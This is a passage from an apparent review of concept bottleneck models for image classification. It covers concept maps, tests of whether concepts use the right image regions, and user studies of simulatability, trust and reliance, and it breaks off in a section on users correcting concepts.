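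In many CBMs, the concept score z is a linear function of the averaged features. It is then also the average of one value per position:

z = average over p of (w · F(p) + b),

where w holds the concept's weights and b is its offset. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, point out that Grad-CAM reduces to the positive part of w · F(p) in this case, apart from a scaling factor. For example, take a grid of four positions, two features, weights of 2 and −1, and no offset.

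| Position | Features | w · F(p) | Shown by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Breast | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wing | 0, 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Background | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The concept score is (5 + 0 − 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.0. The map highlights the head and, faintly, the background. The wing lowered the score by 0.5, but the map does not highlight it.

The map correctly shows which grid positions the score came from, but the vector at the head's position may contain information from the whole bird. This is a particular concern with transformers, networks that exchange information between all patches in every layer.

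### Keeping concept scores as maps

Ordinary CBMs average over the grid before they compute concepts. Some newer designs first compute a score for each concept at every position, so the concept map is part of the prediction and doesn't have to be reconstructed afterwards.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, built SALF-CBM (spatially-aware and label-free CBM) this way. Its concept list comes from GPT, using the prompts and filters from Label-free CBM. To locate each concept, the program draws a red circle on a training image at one of the 49 points of a 7 × 7 grid, then computes CLIP's similarity between the circled image and the concept's name. This similarity tends to depend mostly on what is inside the circle. Repeating this for all 49 points gives a coarse map for each concept.

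A single linear layer, applied separately at each grid position, then learns to reproduce these maps from the backbone's features. The model pools each map into one concept score, and a sparse last layer computes the class. The new layer needs no more weights than an ordinary concept layer, but preparing the training data takes a lot of computation. For ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, CLIP has to process more than 60 million circled pictures.

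| Accuracy | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
| SALF-CBM | 74.4% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Original backbone, sparse last layer | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Original backbone, dense last layer | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |

Keeping the maps did not reduce accuracy compared with Label-free CBM, and it improved accuracy on the two larger datasets. However, these models used Label-free CBM's sparsity settings, which allow far more than five concepts per class.

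To test the maps, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a version whose concepts were the ImageNet classes themselves and compared its maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. The measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and the outline share divided by the area that either covers. SALF-CBM reached 58.3%, compared with 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 55.8% for FullGrad, the best of the six other methods. FullGrad did better on average precision (88.4% against 85.3%). Finding a whole goose is much easier than finding its bill, so the test is weak evidence of how well the maps locate concepts such as "crest". The red circle also leaves the rest of the bird in view, so CLIP may rate "red tail" highly at the tail because it recognises the species.

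The maps allow users to edit concepts in a single region of an image. SALF-CBM classified a picture of traffic lights as a parking meter, and selecting the lights showed that the model had mostly detected sign-related concepts there. When Benou and Riklin Raviv increased the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region, the output changed to "traffic light". A still photograph cannot show the ability to change color, so the correction worked through the phrase's association with the class.

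*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines concept maps with a summary of the whole image. As in SALF-CBM, a linear layer at each position produces the maps. The model also compares the backbone's summary vector with each concept's vector to get one similarity per concept. A cross-attention module, which uses one set of values to weight the other, merges the maps and similarities into the final concept scores. A class map is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by the class's weight for that concept. Training rewards correct class and concept predictions and penalises diffuse maps.

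The main test used RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten classes of everyday objects and animals. It includes outlines for 18 attributes, such as "horns" and "tail". Zhang and colleagues compared SL-CBM's maps with Grad-CAM maps for a post-hoc CBM and for CSS, an earlier CBM that also uses CLIP. The three models in the table have the same type of backbone.

| RIVAL-10 | Post-hoc CBM | CSS | SL-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
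| Class accuracy | 90.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Concept accuracy | 40.0% | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| IoU of concept maps | 4.7% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Share of highlighted area on the concept | 13.9% | 39.3% | 44.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SL-CBM locates concepts better than the other models, but CSS with Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on IoU. A larger share of SL-CBM's highlighted area fell on the concept, though more than half still lay outside it. Both measures also include a factor for class accuracy, which hardly affects the comparison between CSS and SL-CBM. In one example, the map for "tail" missed the tail, which at least revealed that the model had not learned the concept properly.

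On CUB, SL-CBM reached 60.9% accuracy with a small ResNet-18 backbone, and 38.0% with an NEC of 5. M-CBM and SALF-CBM both exceeded 70% with this type of backbone, so SL-CBM is a poor choice for someone who needs short explanations of bird species. SL-CBM's maps also account for less of each concept score than SALF-CBM's do, because part of the score comes from the summary vector, which has no location.

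### Early tests of whether concepts use the right region

Researchers had doubted since 2021 that a concept's score depends on the part of the image the concept describes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew saliency maps for CBMs trained on CUB's cleaned labels, using images whose concepts the models had predicted correctly. They used plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel; SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image; and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

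The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods. Independent training did not help. Margeloiu and colleagues compared only example pictures, by eye, and suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuitable for CBMs, so a bad map can result from a problem with either the concept or the saliency method.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, 2024) avoided this ambiguity by changing the images and measuring how the concept predictions responded. On CUB, they blacked out the area around a body part and compared the effect on concepts about that part with the effect on concepts about other parts. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they masked the bounding boxes of the objects that served as concepts, such as bowls and spoons. They also made simple pictures in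 which each position holds a triangle or a square. The table shows the average change in a concept's predicted probability.

| Model and dataset | Concept's own region masked | Another concept's region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Ordinary CBM, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary CBM, simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which part the mask covered. In one picture, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail covered. For simple shapes, however, the model clearly used the right region.

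Raman and colleagues got worse results from a harsher test on the simple shapes, in which they searched for the change outside a concept's region that would most alter the prediction for that concept. In seven-layer networks, such changes could shift predictions by more than 0.9 on average, although the networks classified every ordinary image correctly. Deeper networks were more vulnerable, even with the same number of weights. But this search can produce images unlike any the model will be given, so the masking results are a better guide to normal use.

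### Why the labels matter

The difference between birds and shapes probably comes from the labels. In the shapes dataset, each shape varies independently of the others, but CUB gives every bird of a species the same labels, so a network can infer the tail from the head.

Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how well this can work. Suppose s facts about other concepts each hold in at least a share β of the images, and each one, when it holds, settles whether the bird has a red tail with an error of at most α. Then some predictor can get "red tail" wrong in at most

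α + (1 − β)ˢ

of the images without using the tail at all. With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 5, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. (The second term is the chance that none of the facts holds, if they occur independently.) Training on labels alone does little to discourage a predictor like that.

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the classes were poker hands. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. When the cards appeared in many combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the correct card. A network without concept training had 30% to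 40%, about what chance would give with three cards.

In another version, every hand of a class had the same three cards. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn to tell them apart. Most of its concepts no longer depended on the right card. Accurate labels and varied combinations therefore matter more than the basic CBM design.

Concepts are harder to locate in real images, even when each image has its own labels. On chest x-rays, Furby and colleagues compared the saliency maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. For the best concepts, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outlines. Some of the training labels were wrong because a program had extracted them from written reports.

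### Context as evidence

A model can reasonably use the rest of the picture. A birdwatcher who recognises a cardinal by its head knows the colour of its hidden tail, and a model that makes the same inference will usually be right. Some concepts also need a large region. Judging a bird's size, for example, may require comparing it with a nearby branch. Raman and colleagues accept that the relevant region for some concepts is the whole image, but they reject the use of context for concepts with a definite location, because a score based on context doesn't show that the feature is present.

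Their objection is convincing for explanations, even if context improves accuracy. If the model infers a black tail from a black body, the explanation lists "black body" and "black tail" as two pieces of evidence when there was only one observation. The inference is also most likely to fail on an unusual bird, which is when a user most needs to check the explanation. Context would be less of a problem if the explanation read "probably has a black tail, judging by the rest of the bird", but a CBM that outputs only a number for "black tail" can't show whether the tail was observed or inferred.

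### Training concepts on their regions

One remedy is to show the model where each concept is. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) first has GPT-4o write concepts that combine a part with a property, such as "black beak", so that each has a natural location. Yan and colleagues' EA-CBM (evidence-aligned CBM) goes further by using outlines of the parts during training. Like SALF-CBM, it computes a map for each concept and averages that map to get the concept's score.

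Three additional loss terms use the outlines. The first matches the features inside the outline to the right concept. The second rewards positive values inside the outline and penalises them outside. The third compares edited copies of the image, and is lower if removing the concept's region reduces the concept score more than removing a similar region elsewhere. The third term is necessary because a map can peak in the right place while its features contain information from other parts of the image.

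Yan and colleagues tested EA-CBM on six datasets with annotated regions, including CUB, using the Concept Trustworthiness Score, which is based on whether a concept's map peaks in the annotated region. EA-CBM beat the best of twelve earlier CBMs by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset. With concept labels and outlines for only 5% of the training images, it still led by 3.4 to 29.3 points. Some advantage is unsurprising, since EA-CBM is trained directly for what the score measures. Its explanations are long because its last layer is dense, though a builder could fit a sparse layer to the same concept scores.

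### Auditing a finished model

When retraining is not possible, an audit can test the concepts from outside the model. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) divide an image into patches, make copies with random combinations of patches blacked out, and record how each concept score changes. They then fit a simpler model that predicts the change from which patches were masked, giving more weight to copies that still resemble the original. The simpler model shows which patches matter for each concept.

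They tried this on 40 photographs of the retina, using 50 masked copies of each photograph and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. The concept scores came from MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, and from a vision-language model that answered questions about the image. The audit needs only concept scores, so it works with these models even though neither is a CBM.

For MedSAM, the simpler model explained 85% of the variation in the score changes, compared with 51% for the vision-language model. This percentage can be high even if a concept depends on the wrong part of the image. When Mollapour and colleagues compared the important patches for MedSAM's lesion concept with the true lesions, the ROC-AUC was between 18% and 37% on the four datasets, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

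Reliability also varied between concepts. For the vision-language model, the correlation between the amount of relevant evidence masked and the change in score was 0.58 to 0.71 for blood vessels, but only 0.18 to 0.45 for lesions. Adding a hospital logo substantially changed MedSAM's explanations for vessels but left most of those for the optic disc unchanged. An overall grade for each model would have hidden these differences. The audit used only about seven patches per image, so one patch could cover a lesion along with much healthy tissue.

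### What a saliency map cannot show

Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the evidence is. If the map for "crest" highlights the top of a cardinal's head, the concept's score might depend on the crest's shape or on its red colour. The maps for "crest" and "red crown" could look identical.

Saliency maps are also poor at explaining the absence of a concept. The crest score of a bird without a crest may be low because its head is smooth, but Grad-CAM removes negative values, so the map may be blank or highlight something unimportant. Brightness can also mislead, because programs usually rescale each map to its own maximum, which makes a concept with a contribution of 0.1 look as vivid as one with a contribution of 4.0. Each map should therefore appear beside its concept's contribution.

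Above all, a highlighted region is not proof that the score would change without it. That requires an experiment.

### Masking a region and measuring the change

The following test adapts the comparison that Yan and colleagues use in training. It needs only a few dozen images per concept.

1. Choose images in which the concept is clearly visible, and outline it by hand. For CUB, check each photograph instead of relying on the species-wide label.
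2. Outline at least two control regions of about the same size elsewhere on the bird. Controls in the background would be too easy.
3. Mask one region at a time. Use blurred image content with soft edges, then repeat with the average colour, since a black patch can disturb the network by itself.
4. Run the whole model on each copy and record the concept score. Subtract the average drop for the controls from the drop for the concept's own region.
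5. Repeat this for all the images, and report the typical difference and how often it is positive.
6. Reverse the test by masking everything except the concept.

Suppose the crest score in the cardinal photograph falls from 1.5 to −0.7 when the crest is masked, and to 1.3 and 1.4 when control patches of the belly and wing are masked. Masking the crest lowers the score by 2.2 and masking the controls lowers it by an average of 0.15. The difference is 2.05, so the score clearly depends on the crest. If the score had instead fallen to 1.2 with the crest masked and to 0.9 and 1.1 with the controls masked, the difference would be −0.2, and the model would be predicting the crest from the rest of the bird.

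We can use the same numbers to check whether the region matters for the class. With a crest score of −0.7 and no other changes, cardinal gets 3.45 and tanager 2.7, so the model would still output "cardinal". In practice, the mask may also change other concept scores, so step 4 runs the whole model.

A small drop in step 4 may mean that the score does not depend on the crest, or that it depends on the crest together with other clues that are sufficient without it. Step 6 helps to tell these apart, because a score that stays high when only the crest is visible must be using it. If the score instead falls to its average level in step 6, the explanation should not present "crest" as something the model detected.

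## Testing whether people can understand and predict the model

A short, correct explanation can still fail if people misread it. Before asking whether people trust the model, researchers can test how many concepts people will read, whether they recognise a concept in pictures, and whether they can predict the model's output. The ability to predict the model's output, including its wrong answers, is usually called simulatability.

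### How many concepts people will read

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to work with explanations of a scene classifier. Each person's explanation used either 8, 16 or 32 weighted concepts, or ten example pictures per class and no concepts. In the concept groups, people ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph. As they ticked, the program added up the weights for each of four scene classes. They then guessed which class the model had chosen.

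| Explanation | People | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 25 | 11.6 s | | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of a photograph's concepts that people ticked. For the concept groups, the last column counts the class with the highest total as the person's prediction.

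With longer lists, people took more time and missed more concepts. The researchers halved the number of photographs for the 32-concept group because the full set was overwhelming. But the accuracy of people's predictions hardly changed, probably because the added concepts had small weights. All the groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, but people shown concepts did little better than those shown example pictures. Individual results varied so much, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, that groups of 25 people are too small to establish whether concepts have any advantage.

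The task was also easier than real use. Ramaswamy and colleagues included only photographs for which the correct concepts lead to the model's output, so someone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. People lost about 35 points by misjudging what was in the pictures. Users of a CBM must also deal with concept scores that can differ from what the picture contains.

The often-cited limit of 32 concepts comes from a separate question about preferences. People chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts after being shown a chart of how often each one agreed with the model. Of these people, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for 4. They were balancing length against correctness, so their choices don't show how many concepts people can understand. Recognition had already dropped by more than ten points between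 8 and 16 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations than the crowd workers did.

### Recognising a concept from its images

People also need to see what a concept's example images have in common. Benou and Riklin Raviv tested this for SALF-CBM, their model with a map for each concept. They showed 25 users the five test images that most activated a unit. Users rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a concept and whether the unit's label described it. They tested 20 units from SALF-CBM and 20 from an ordinary ResNet-50, whose units an automatic tool had labelled. Half of each set came from the 30% of units that the tool rated most interpretable, and half came from the rest.

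SALF-CBM got significantly higher ratings on both questions, for both the more and the less interpretable units. The procedure follows Rao and colleagues' earlier user study of DN-CBM.

High ratings are still weak evidence that people know what a unit responds to, since the top images may not reveal that it also responds to something else, and a label can lead people to see a similarity among the images. A stricter test would use questions that have a right answer. For example, after studying the top images for "crest", people could see two new photographs, one of a red bird without a crest and one of a grey bird with a crest, and say which has the higher crest score.

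### Predicting the output of sparse and dense layers

A 2021 experiment by Wong and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that sparsity itself helps people. They used an ImageNet network trained to resist small changes to its input, once with a dense last layer and once with a sparse one. Crowd workers saw five of the features that the last layer used for one class, but not the name of the class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image that strongly activates it, with its weight on a scale from 0 to 100. The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the class.

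The experiment had 2,000 tasks, half for each layer, covering 100 classes. Five workers did each task, and a majority vote weighted by their confidence decided the group's answer. Random guessing would give 33.3% accuracy.

| Right answer | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Photograph shows the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Photograph shows another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

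The last row is the most convincing because workers had to use the model's features to choose a photograph of something other than the hidden class, so identifying that class wasn't enough to succeed.

The comparison tests how well five features represent a whole layer. The sparse layer used an average of 39 features per class and the dense one 2,048, so five features are a far larger share of the sparse layer. That advantage is realistic, since nobody will read 2,048 features, but it doesn't show that a class with five features is easier to predict than one with 39. The votes also combine several people's answers, so a person working alone might do worse. The features had no names, and the result may not hold for features from ordinary networks, whose synthetic images are often hard to make out.

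### Adding local explanations to global ones

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested global and local explanations on people who work with machine learning. The model was an ordinary image classifier, not a CBM. Their method estimates how strongly concepts such as "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape" influence the output "zebra", either across the class or for one picture. For each of 40 pictures, the 78 participants (38 researchers and 40 practitioners) said whether they would call it a zebra and whether they thought the model would.

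All participants received basic facts about the model, including its accuracy and some example predictions. One group of 27 got only these facts, a second group of 28 also got the global explanation, and a third group of 23 got the global explanation plus a local one for every picture. The table gives the share of the model's answers that participants predicted correctly. A picture counts as disputed if fewer than 80% of participants agreed on whether it showed a zebra.

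| Pictures | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 19 the model got right | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 10 disputed | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 11 the model got wrong | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Only the group with local explanations did significantly better. Weighted by the number of pictures, the lower rows average 0.66, 0.65 and 0.78, so the advantage may be slightly smaller than the first row suggests. The global explanation did not help, and may have hurt slightly. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task was about single pictures, many of them borderline, which is a poor test of what a global explanation is good for. Some participants in the third group reported using the global scores to decide how much each local score should count. The study had no group with only local explanations, so it can't show how much this contributed.

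The gain may also have come from clues to the model's answer in the local scores, which are computed from its response to the same picture. For a picture of a cross between a zebra and a donkey, all the concept scores were zero, and the model's answer was "not zebra". Participants could have learned that low scores mean "not zebra" without understanding why, although some wondered whether they could read zeros that way. This problem is greater with a CBM, because its concept contributions add up to the class score. In the invented bird model, the contributions total 6.75 for cardinal and 0.5 for tanager, so someone who sees them can predict the answer by picking the larger total.

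On the pictures the model got wrong, the six-point improvement was not statistically significant. There were only 11 such pictures, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. It does not show whether explanations help people foresee the model's errors, which is where prediction would be most useful.

### Preferences and repeated use

These experiments from 2021 and 2022 used older models, and none tested a CBM. Two studies from 2025 are closer to current CBMs but don't measure how well people can predict the model.

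Schrodi and colleagues asked ten people with a machine-learning background to compare explanations from their selective CBM and from Label-free CBM. Each person rated explanations for 20 ImageNet pictures, 200 in all, and both models were wrong on 20% of them. Each explanation showed names and example images for the five concepts that contributed most, but no numbers. The participants found the selective CBM more comprehensible in about 65% to 70% of cases and Label-free CBM in about 15%. Results were similar for right and wrong predictions. Their most common reason, given in 66.5% of cases, was that the concepts were relevant to the prediction.

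The preference is understandable, because in 11 examples that Schrodi and colleagues inspected themselves, 49 of the selective CBM's 55 listed concepts were visible in the picture, compared with 14 of 55 for Label-free CBM. When Label-free CBM mistook a broom for a flute, its concepts included "bagpipe" and "bassoon case". Comprehensible explanations don't necessarily help people predict the model, and the study didn't test whether these did, since participants never had to say what either model would output. The sample was also small, with only ten people.

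In the other study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people worked with a CBM over many rounds. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 lay people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Of the blackjack players, 52 had sliders that let them change concept scores and see whether the suggestion changed. Only 23 of them used the sliders, making 243 changes. About two thirds of the changes were adjustments rather than clear corrections, and 29 of the 243 changed the suggested move.

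Furby and colleagues conclude that people needed several interactions to understand how the model decides. That fits the slider data, since most single changes didn't alter the move and people could learn little from them about where the decision would change. Studies that show each explanation once may therefore underestimate what a practised user could learn. Furby and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, on finding biases and predicting outputs, in which concept explanations underperformed, so their small advantage over example pictures in 2022 was not the only disappointing result.

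### Where the limit of five concepts comes from

Many sparse models allow about five concepts per class or per decision. Researchers give quite varied reasons for their limits, but these reasons don't establish that about five is the number people can handle.

| Researchers | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 5 non-zero weights per class on average | A user can easily look through them |
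| Norrenbrock and colleagues | 5 features per class | A psychology paper from 1956, and little accuracy gained from more |
| Bogani and colleagues | 6 concepts in the whole model | Ramaswamy and colleagues' study |
| Furby and colleagues | Only some of the concepts visible at first, in a scrollable list | Ramaswamy and colleagues' study |
| Panousis and Marcos | Up to 70 concepts shown per image | To avoid overwhelming users |

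Norrenbrock and colleagues cite George Miller's psychology paper "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two" for the claim that people can comfortably process five concepts at once. Miller reviewed experiments on two abilities. People could reliably tell apart only about seven levels of a single quality, such as the pitch of a tone, and could repeat back about seven items, such as digits or words, after seeing or hearing them once. Five is the lower end of Miller's range of seven plus or minus two.

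Reading an explanation differs from both abilities. The list of concepts stays on the screen, so nobody has to memorise it. The reader has to find each concept in the picture, consider its weight and compare classes. Miller's experiments didn't cover any of these tasks. Miller also counted in "chunks", whose size depends on what a person knows. "Streaked breast with a central spot" may be one chunk for a birdwatcher and several for a beginner. Memory matters more when someone compares several classes, but a limit of five concepts per class still allows up to 20 across four species.

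The study by Ramaswamy et al. doesn't support a limit of five either. The shortest list in their recognition task had eight concepts, and only 12% of people preferred four. Wong et al. and Schrodi et al. both displayed five features or concepts, but neither team varied the number to see what people could manage.

The better argument for using five concepts is that doing so sacrifices little accuracy. QPM gained only 0.6 points on CUB when it could use ten features per class, and five concepts are quicker to check than ten. Five is therefore a sensible default, but these studies don't justify leaving out a sixth or seventh concept when it is needed to tell two species apart.

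### A small test protocol

A builder can run a better test of simulatability with one pair of classes that the model often confuses, such as two sparrows. Participants first study ten practice photographs with the model's output for each. They then predict the model's output for each of 20 new photographs twice, first from the photograph alone and then after seeing the model's concept scores, but not the contributions or totals. If they do much better with the scores, they understand the weights but see different concepts in the photographs than the model detects.

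The builder should randomly assign people to three groups. The first gets no explanation, only practice photographs with the model's outputs. The second also gets the class weights and prototype images, which stay visible throughout. The third gets all of this plus local explanations, but only for the practice photographs, because an explanation of a test photograph could reveal the answer. To test the five-concept limit, the builder can add groups that use a version of the model trained with ten or fifteen concepts per class. All groups should see photographs that both versions classify the same way.

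The model should be wrong on half of the test photographs, with both species equally common among the photographs it gets right and those it gets wrong. The practice set should have the same mix, and participants should know this. Bogani et al. and Schrodi et al. used a 20% error rate, which is closer to real use but makes a poor test of prediction, because anyone who recognises the birds can score 80% by always naming the true species, without knowing how the model works.

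The main score is the average of people's accuracy on photographs the model gets right and their accuracy on those it gets wrong. The table uses invented results to compare this score with the overall accuracy the same people would get if the model were wrong on 20% of the photographs.

| Participants | Model right | Model wrong | Average of the two | Plain accuracy with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
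| Always name the true species | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| No explanation | 95% | 15% | 55% | 79% |
| Class weights and prototypes | 90% | 40% | 65% | 80% |

The explanation improves the average by ten points but the plain accuracy by only one. The builder should report the difference from the group without explanations and its confidence interval, the two separate accuracies, and the median time per photograph. If people vary as much as in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, where the standard deviation was about 24 points, the builder needs about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

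## Testing whether people trust the model and decide better with it

People who understand a model may still follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, so researchers have also tested whether people trust CBMs and make better decisions with them. Some of the results seem to conflict only because researchers use "trust" to mean several things.

### What "trust" can mean

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system in general, usually in a questionnaire. Belief in a prediction is how sure someone is that a particular output is right. Reliance is how often people's decisions follow the model's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

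How often users agree with a model doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. The table shows three invented users who sort birds into two species with help from a model that is right 80% of the time.

| User | Follows the model when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Overall agreement | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follows at random, 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
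| Follows selectively | 90% | 30% | 78% | 86% |

The random follower would be right more often by always following the model, even though their agreement rate equals the model's accuracy and could be mistaken for well-matched trust. The selective user agrees slightly less often and is right six points more often than the model. Some agreement is also coincidence, because a person who never looks at the model's output will often give the same answer.

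Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. The design changes under test improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The three teams that tested CBMs measured different things:

| Researchers | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Panousis and Marcos | Belief that a prediction is right |
| Bogani and colleagues | Stated trust, confidence in one's own answer, and accuracy, split by whether the model was right |
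| Furby and colleagues | Agreement with the model, which they treat as trust, and accuracy |

### Judging a model from its active concepts

Panousis and Marcos tested whether people's trust rises with Clarity, their combined score for accuracy, sparsity and concept precision. They ran several models on 100 bird photographs from CUB, which produced 800 lists of active concepts. Each list showed every active concept and its contribution, in green if it supported the class the model predicted and in red if it opposed it. Fifty participants, who needed no knowledge of birds, each judged 30 lists chosen at random.

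Participants judged from the concepts alone whether the model had classified the bird correctly. They answered on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). Panousis and Marcos averaged the answers for each model and called the result trust. The last column below adds the approximate 95% interval that the standard formula gives for eight models.

| Property of the model | Correlation with average trust | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
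|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Concept precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 | −0.13 to 0.93 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 | −0.88 to 0.35 |

The participants made 1,500 judgements, but each correlation uses only eight points, one per model. The number eight comes from dividing the 800 lists by the 100 photographs, and the p-values are consistent with it. With so few points, the intervals for Clarity and precision overlap almost completely, so the study can't establish that Clarity predicts trust better than precision alone does.

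The eight models also fall into two groups. Those with a concept predictor trained on CUB's labels had an average trust of 0.79 and an average Clarity of 0.56. Those that used CLIP's similarity scores had averages of −0.03 and 0.25. When two groups are this far apart in trust, anything else that differs between them will correlate strongly with trust. The link between Clarity and trust would be more convincing if it also held within each group, but the published correlations pool both groups.

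There is little sign that short lists created the trust. Leaving sparsity out of the formula gave the same correlation of 0.97, and versions that weighted sparsity about a tenth as much as accuracy gave the highest, 0.98. In a regression with both Clarity and sparsity, sparsity had no detectable effect (p = 0.99), but this is hard to interpret because Clarity already contains sparsity and eight data points are too few to separate the two.

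The negative correlation with accuracy could easily be due to chance, but people's beliefs did not reflect how often the models were right. An average rating near zero means "I can't tell", yet the CLIP-based models with learned gates classified between 59% and 83% of CUB's birds correctly. Participants had good reason to doubt these models' explanations, since most of the active concepts were wrong. But a model can predict correctly even when its explanation is wrong, and Panousis and Marcos do not report whether people rated right predictions higher than wrong ones. The study therefore measured how believable the models were, but not whether people knew when to believe them.

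### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested people's decisions directly in the largest user study of CBMs so far. After exclusions, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species, Le Conte's or Savannah. The researchers expected emails to be familiar but concepts such as "operational tone" to be open to interpretation. The birds were unfamiliar, but marks such as a striped chest are easier to check.

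Each person worked in one of four conditions: no support, the model's predicted class, the class with the detected concepts, or the class with concepts that the person could change. Both models had six concepts, three for each class. Blue boxes marked the concepts the model had detected, and grey boxes marked those it had not. Everyone classified ten items. The model was right on eight, so a person who always followed it would score 80%. Participants got no feedback on their answers, and those with support were warned that the system could make mistakes.

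Three figures for birds in the table are marked "about", two with model support and one without. They are calculated from the other columns, given that the model was wrong on two of every ten birds. Rounding could shift them by four or five points.

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Class only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
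| Class and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Class and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

With emails, all three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy, with no significant differences between them. With birds, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people without support. Neither group differed significantly from the one given only the class (p = 1 and p = 0.64), so these results do not establish that concepts help more than the class alone.

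The groups with concepts scored two or three points above the model's 80%. Teams of people and AI often fail to achieve even this small lead. A review of 106 experiments, which Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) cite in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that such teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

The benefit came from cases where the model was right. When it was wrong about a bird, every supported group did worse than people without support, though none of these differences was significant. The group that saw concepts but couldn't change them did worst, at about 50% correct compared with about 69% for people without support (p = 0.058). When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the class (p = 0.047). Concepts may help people reject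 wrong advice mainly when they know enough to form their own opinion, as most people do about emails.

Part of the advantage with birds may come from the instructions. All participants saw three example photographs of each species, but only the groups with concepts got a list of six marks to look for, with definitions and the species each mark indicates. This list would help a beginner even if the model's boxes were blank. Bogani and colleagues cite an experiment by Das and colleagues with two games, in which players with concept explanations improved more from one unaided session to the next. That also suggests explanations can teach the task. A group with the list of marks but no detected concepts would show how much of the gain comes from teaching.

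The bird study excluded 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 of whom had no support. Bogani and colleagues then assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups to even out the group sizes. The results were the same for the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned at random. But the remaining people without support may have been unusually attentive, in which case the study understates the benefit of support.

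### When people corrected the concepts

Some people could switch each concept on or off with a click. They made an average of 6.9 changes across ten emails and 9.6 across ten birds, out of 60 boxes.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when the model had the concept wrong | 22% | 33% |
| Changed when the model had the concept right | 9% | 5% |
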